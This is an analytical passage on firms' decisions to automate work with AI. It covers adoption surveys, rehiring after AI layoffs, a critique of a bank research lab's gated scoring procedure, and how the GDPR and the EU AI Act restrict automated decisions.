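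None of these answers shows whether a firm had estimated how often the system would err, what review would cost or how large a rare loss could be. They also describe whole firms rather than tasks, so a bank that uses AI to draft emails but has refused to let it decide on loans counts as a user. Surveys also differ in what they count as use. The US survey found about 18% of firms using AI and Eurostat about 20%, while the European Central Bank found 70% because it counted very infrequent use. Only 7% of the firms in the European Central Bank's survey called their use significant. St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* adds that the main US survey asks one general question, whereas the European one lists eight technologies and may remind firms of uses they would otherwise leave out.

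### Following rivals

An experiment within the European Central Bank's survey gives better evidence of what influences firms' investment in AI, because it does not depend on the reasons they state. Firms first guessed what share of similar domestic firms had invested in AI. About 80% guessed too low, and the average guess across all firms was 18 percentage points below the true share. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true share. Those firms planned to put almost 2 percentage points more of their total investment into AI than the other half did. This effect is substantial, since the average planned share was about 9%.

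The firms learned only that others had invested, and nothing about error rates, savings or how the investments turned out. Copying rivals can still be sensible if the rivals have tested the technology, because their investment is then indirect evidence that it works. But if most of the others were also following someone else, their number adds little evidence.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) tested a different kind of information on German tax advisers. Learning about the automation potential of several occupations raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the job vacancies they posted. Both experiments measured plans for AI, which firms do not always carry out. Early adopters' stated reasons for using AI also did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by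 TechInformed.

### Regret and rehiring

Commercial companies have asked the most direct questions about regret. The recruiter Robert Half surveyed hiring managers in 2026, including 1,365 in Canada, according to HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that just under a third of the US and Canadian managers who had cut a role primarily because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one. The most common reason was that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. In terms of the cost formula for partial deferral, managers who gave this reason had underestimated the review cost.

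Reports differ on whether the third is a share of all hiring managers or only of those who had cut a role because of AI. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the figure as 32% of all US hiring managers. If a fifth of managers had cut a role because of AI, a third of that group would be 6% or 7% of all managers. Robert Half also earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in the finding.

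Illingworth also cites an April 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. Of the business leaders surveyed, 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those, or about 21% of all respondents, said that some of the decisions had been wrong. These figures don't measure what share of their redundancies the leaders thought were wrong.

A firm may rehire because it has grown or needs the same job title for different work, so rehiring does not prove that automation failed. The surveys don't compare roles cut for automation with roles cut for other reasons, some of which also come back. They also miss managers who made a mistake and did not correct it. For projects abandoned before launch, the anonymous practitioner survey by Chappidi and Singh is more useful, even though it covers only 12 of them, because it asked why they were abandoned and had no backing from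 a recruiting or software business.

### The gates of a written procedure

A written procedure can make an organization consider costs it would otherwise overlook. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose one for deciding whether to automate a role. They work at the research lab of the bank Santander, though the procedure is not official bank policy. A role passes through five gates in order and then a composite check. The first failure decides the outcome:

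| Gate | To pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | People keep the role |
| 2. Loss of know-how that is hard to write down | Score below 0.70 | People keep the role |
| 3. Loss of resilience | Score below 0.70 | People keep the role |
| 4. Regulatory exposure | Score below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| 5. Loss of trust | Score below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
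| Composite | Score below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

Each score from gate 2 onward is a weighted sum of three parts between 0 and 1. Regulatory exposure, for example, combines the decision's consequences, the legal situation in the country, and the cost of bringing people back later. For a loan-approval role in the UK, the paper calculates

0.4 × 1.000 + 0.4 × 0.913 + 0.2 × 0.400 = 0.85.

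The role fails gate 4, so a person has to supervise the AI. The composite score is

0.30 × know-how + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × trust.

The composite check is meant to catch roles with several moderate risks. A role that scores 0.65 on all four would pass every gate but fail this check.

The paper applies the procedure to four invented roles, each with a 50% saving. Invoice entry passes every check, with a composite of 0.10, so the organization automates it. People continue to do incident triage, which scores 0.82 on resilience because no manual backup exists and five other automated systems depend on it. They also continue to do senior architecture reviews, which score 0.80 on know-how. Coaching for managers scores 0.83 on trust, so AI only assists.

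A second calculation, for whole processes, divides the total time for automated tasks by the total time for all tasks. If the share is at least 80%, the procedure issues a warning, unless the law requires a human step in the process. Suppose a loan process has five equally long tasks. If AI does all five, the share is 100% and the warning appears. If the law requires a person to supervise underwriting, the share is 80%, but there is no warning because of the legal requirement.

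The exemption depends on whether the law requires a person's involvement, not on how well that person checks. If the bank chose to have the same person supervise underwriting in the same way, the share would still be 80%, but the warning would appear. A legally required signature that takes one minute would cancel the warning even if AI did the other 99 minutes of work.

### Which numbers have a basis

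The authors chose almost all of the procedure's numbers. The appendix says that the thresholds come from regulation, the difficulty of reversing some decisions and the four examples. However, the limitations section says that experts at the lab agreed on all the weights and thresholds and did not fit them to outcomes. A study testing the procedure against past decisions is under way but has no results yet.

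The paper also reports that the composite threshold of 0.60 was calibrated on the four examples. Only invoice entry reached that check, and it scored 0.10, so any threshold above 0.10 would have produced the same four outcomes.

The paper shows that the gate thresholds could rise by 14% without changing the result for any example. But that test keeps the answers on the input form fixed, and several of those are ratings on which two analysts could easily differ. By the paper's formulas, the score for architecture reviews would fall from 0.80 to about 0.68, and the role would pass gate 2, if an analyst rated the need for expert judgment 4 instead of 5, rated the documentation one point higher, and called the impact of errors "high" instead of "critical".

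One part of the resilience formula appears to be reversed. It assigns a lower risk to automating a role whose staff detect new kinds of threats, although removing those people should be more dangerous. The score of 0.82 for incident triage fits staff who do not detect such threats. If they did, the score would fall to about 0.65, and the role would pass the gate that now prevents its automation.

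None of the form's 40 fields is for the error rate of the system or of people. At gate 1 an organization enters the cost per case with and without AI, and by default counts only direct savings. The insurer would enter $6.00 for a person and $0.20 for the system, a saving of 97%. Once errors are included, full automation costs $10.20 against $8.00 and should fail. The paper allows an organization to add the value of better or worse quality but does not require it. A percentage threshold also ignores scale, so it would reject a 14% saving on a task that costs $100 million a year and accept a 50% saving on one that costs $10,000.

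The procedure does include costs that the earlier formulas handled poorly, such as the loss of expertise that Ford discovered too late. It also leaves a record that a regulator can check, because the same inputs always give the same decision. A deployer would need to add measured error rates for both people and the system before relying on that decision. *READY or Not* obtains such rates from recorded outputs, but only for the system.

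### Rules that decide by category

Laws often restrict automation by type of decision, without using scores. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

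The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Developers must design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a deployer can let the system decide many cases alone if the GDPR and other laws allow it.

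The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council adopted a delay in June 2026. According to the AI Council at BCCI, the delay had been signed but was not yet in force on July 22 because the EU's Official Journal had not published it. The European Commission's original proposal for the delay set December 2, 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

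Fixed categories are easy to apply. A bank doesn't need error rates to know that a loan refusal has significant effects, and a legislator doesn't have to wait decades for enough cases to measure a rare loss. Categories also protect people whose losses the deployer would not count, and they are harder to manipulate than ratings on a form. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that an organization could adjust their settings to justify a decision it had already made on cost, and they propose signed records of every change as a safeguard.

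Their formula shows how a score can dilute a legal requirement. Suppose a German bank wants to automate the screening of job applicants, for which the AI Act requires human oversight. The role handles sensitive data but involves neither customers nor credit, so the part of the score for consequences is only 0.11. Even with the highest possible values for the other two parts, regulatory exposure is

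0.4 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.64,

which is below 0.70. Another gate might stop the bank, but the legal requirement cannot do so through gate 4. A rule that simply requires oversight for recruitment does not have this problem.

However, a category rule can be easy to satisfy in name only. A deployer can have an employee approve hundreds of automated refusals an hour, and a regulator then has to prove that the employee had no real influence. The experiments with radiologists showed that people can miss most of a system's errors even when looking for them.

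The main objection is that a category does not show how well people do the task. Suppose caseworkers decide 10,000 benefit applications a year and get 5% wrong, while a system would get 3% wrong. A rule that reserves every decision for caseworkers then causes 200 additional wrong decisions a year. The additional errors would continue until someone changed the law, even if the system improved. The rule may still be right if the system's errors are much more harmful or fall on people who cannot appeal, but establishing that requires comparing the system's errors with the caseworkers', which the category was supposed to make unnecessary.

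A regulator can keep a fixed rule and still weigh, on behalf of every firm, whether the safeguard it requires is worth the cost. Europe's aviation regulator did this with the second pilot on large airliners, and airlines may not decide the question for themselves.
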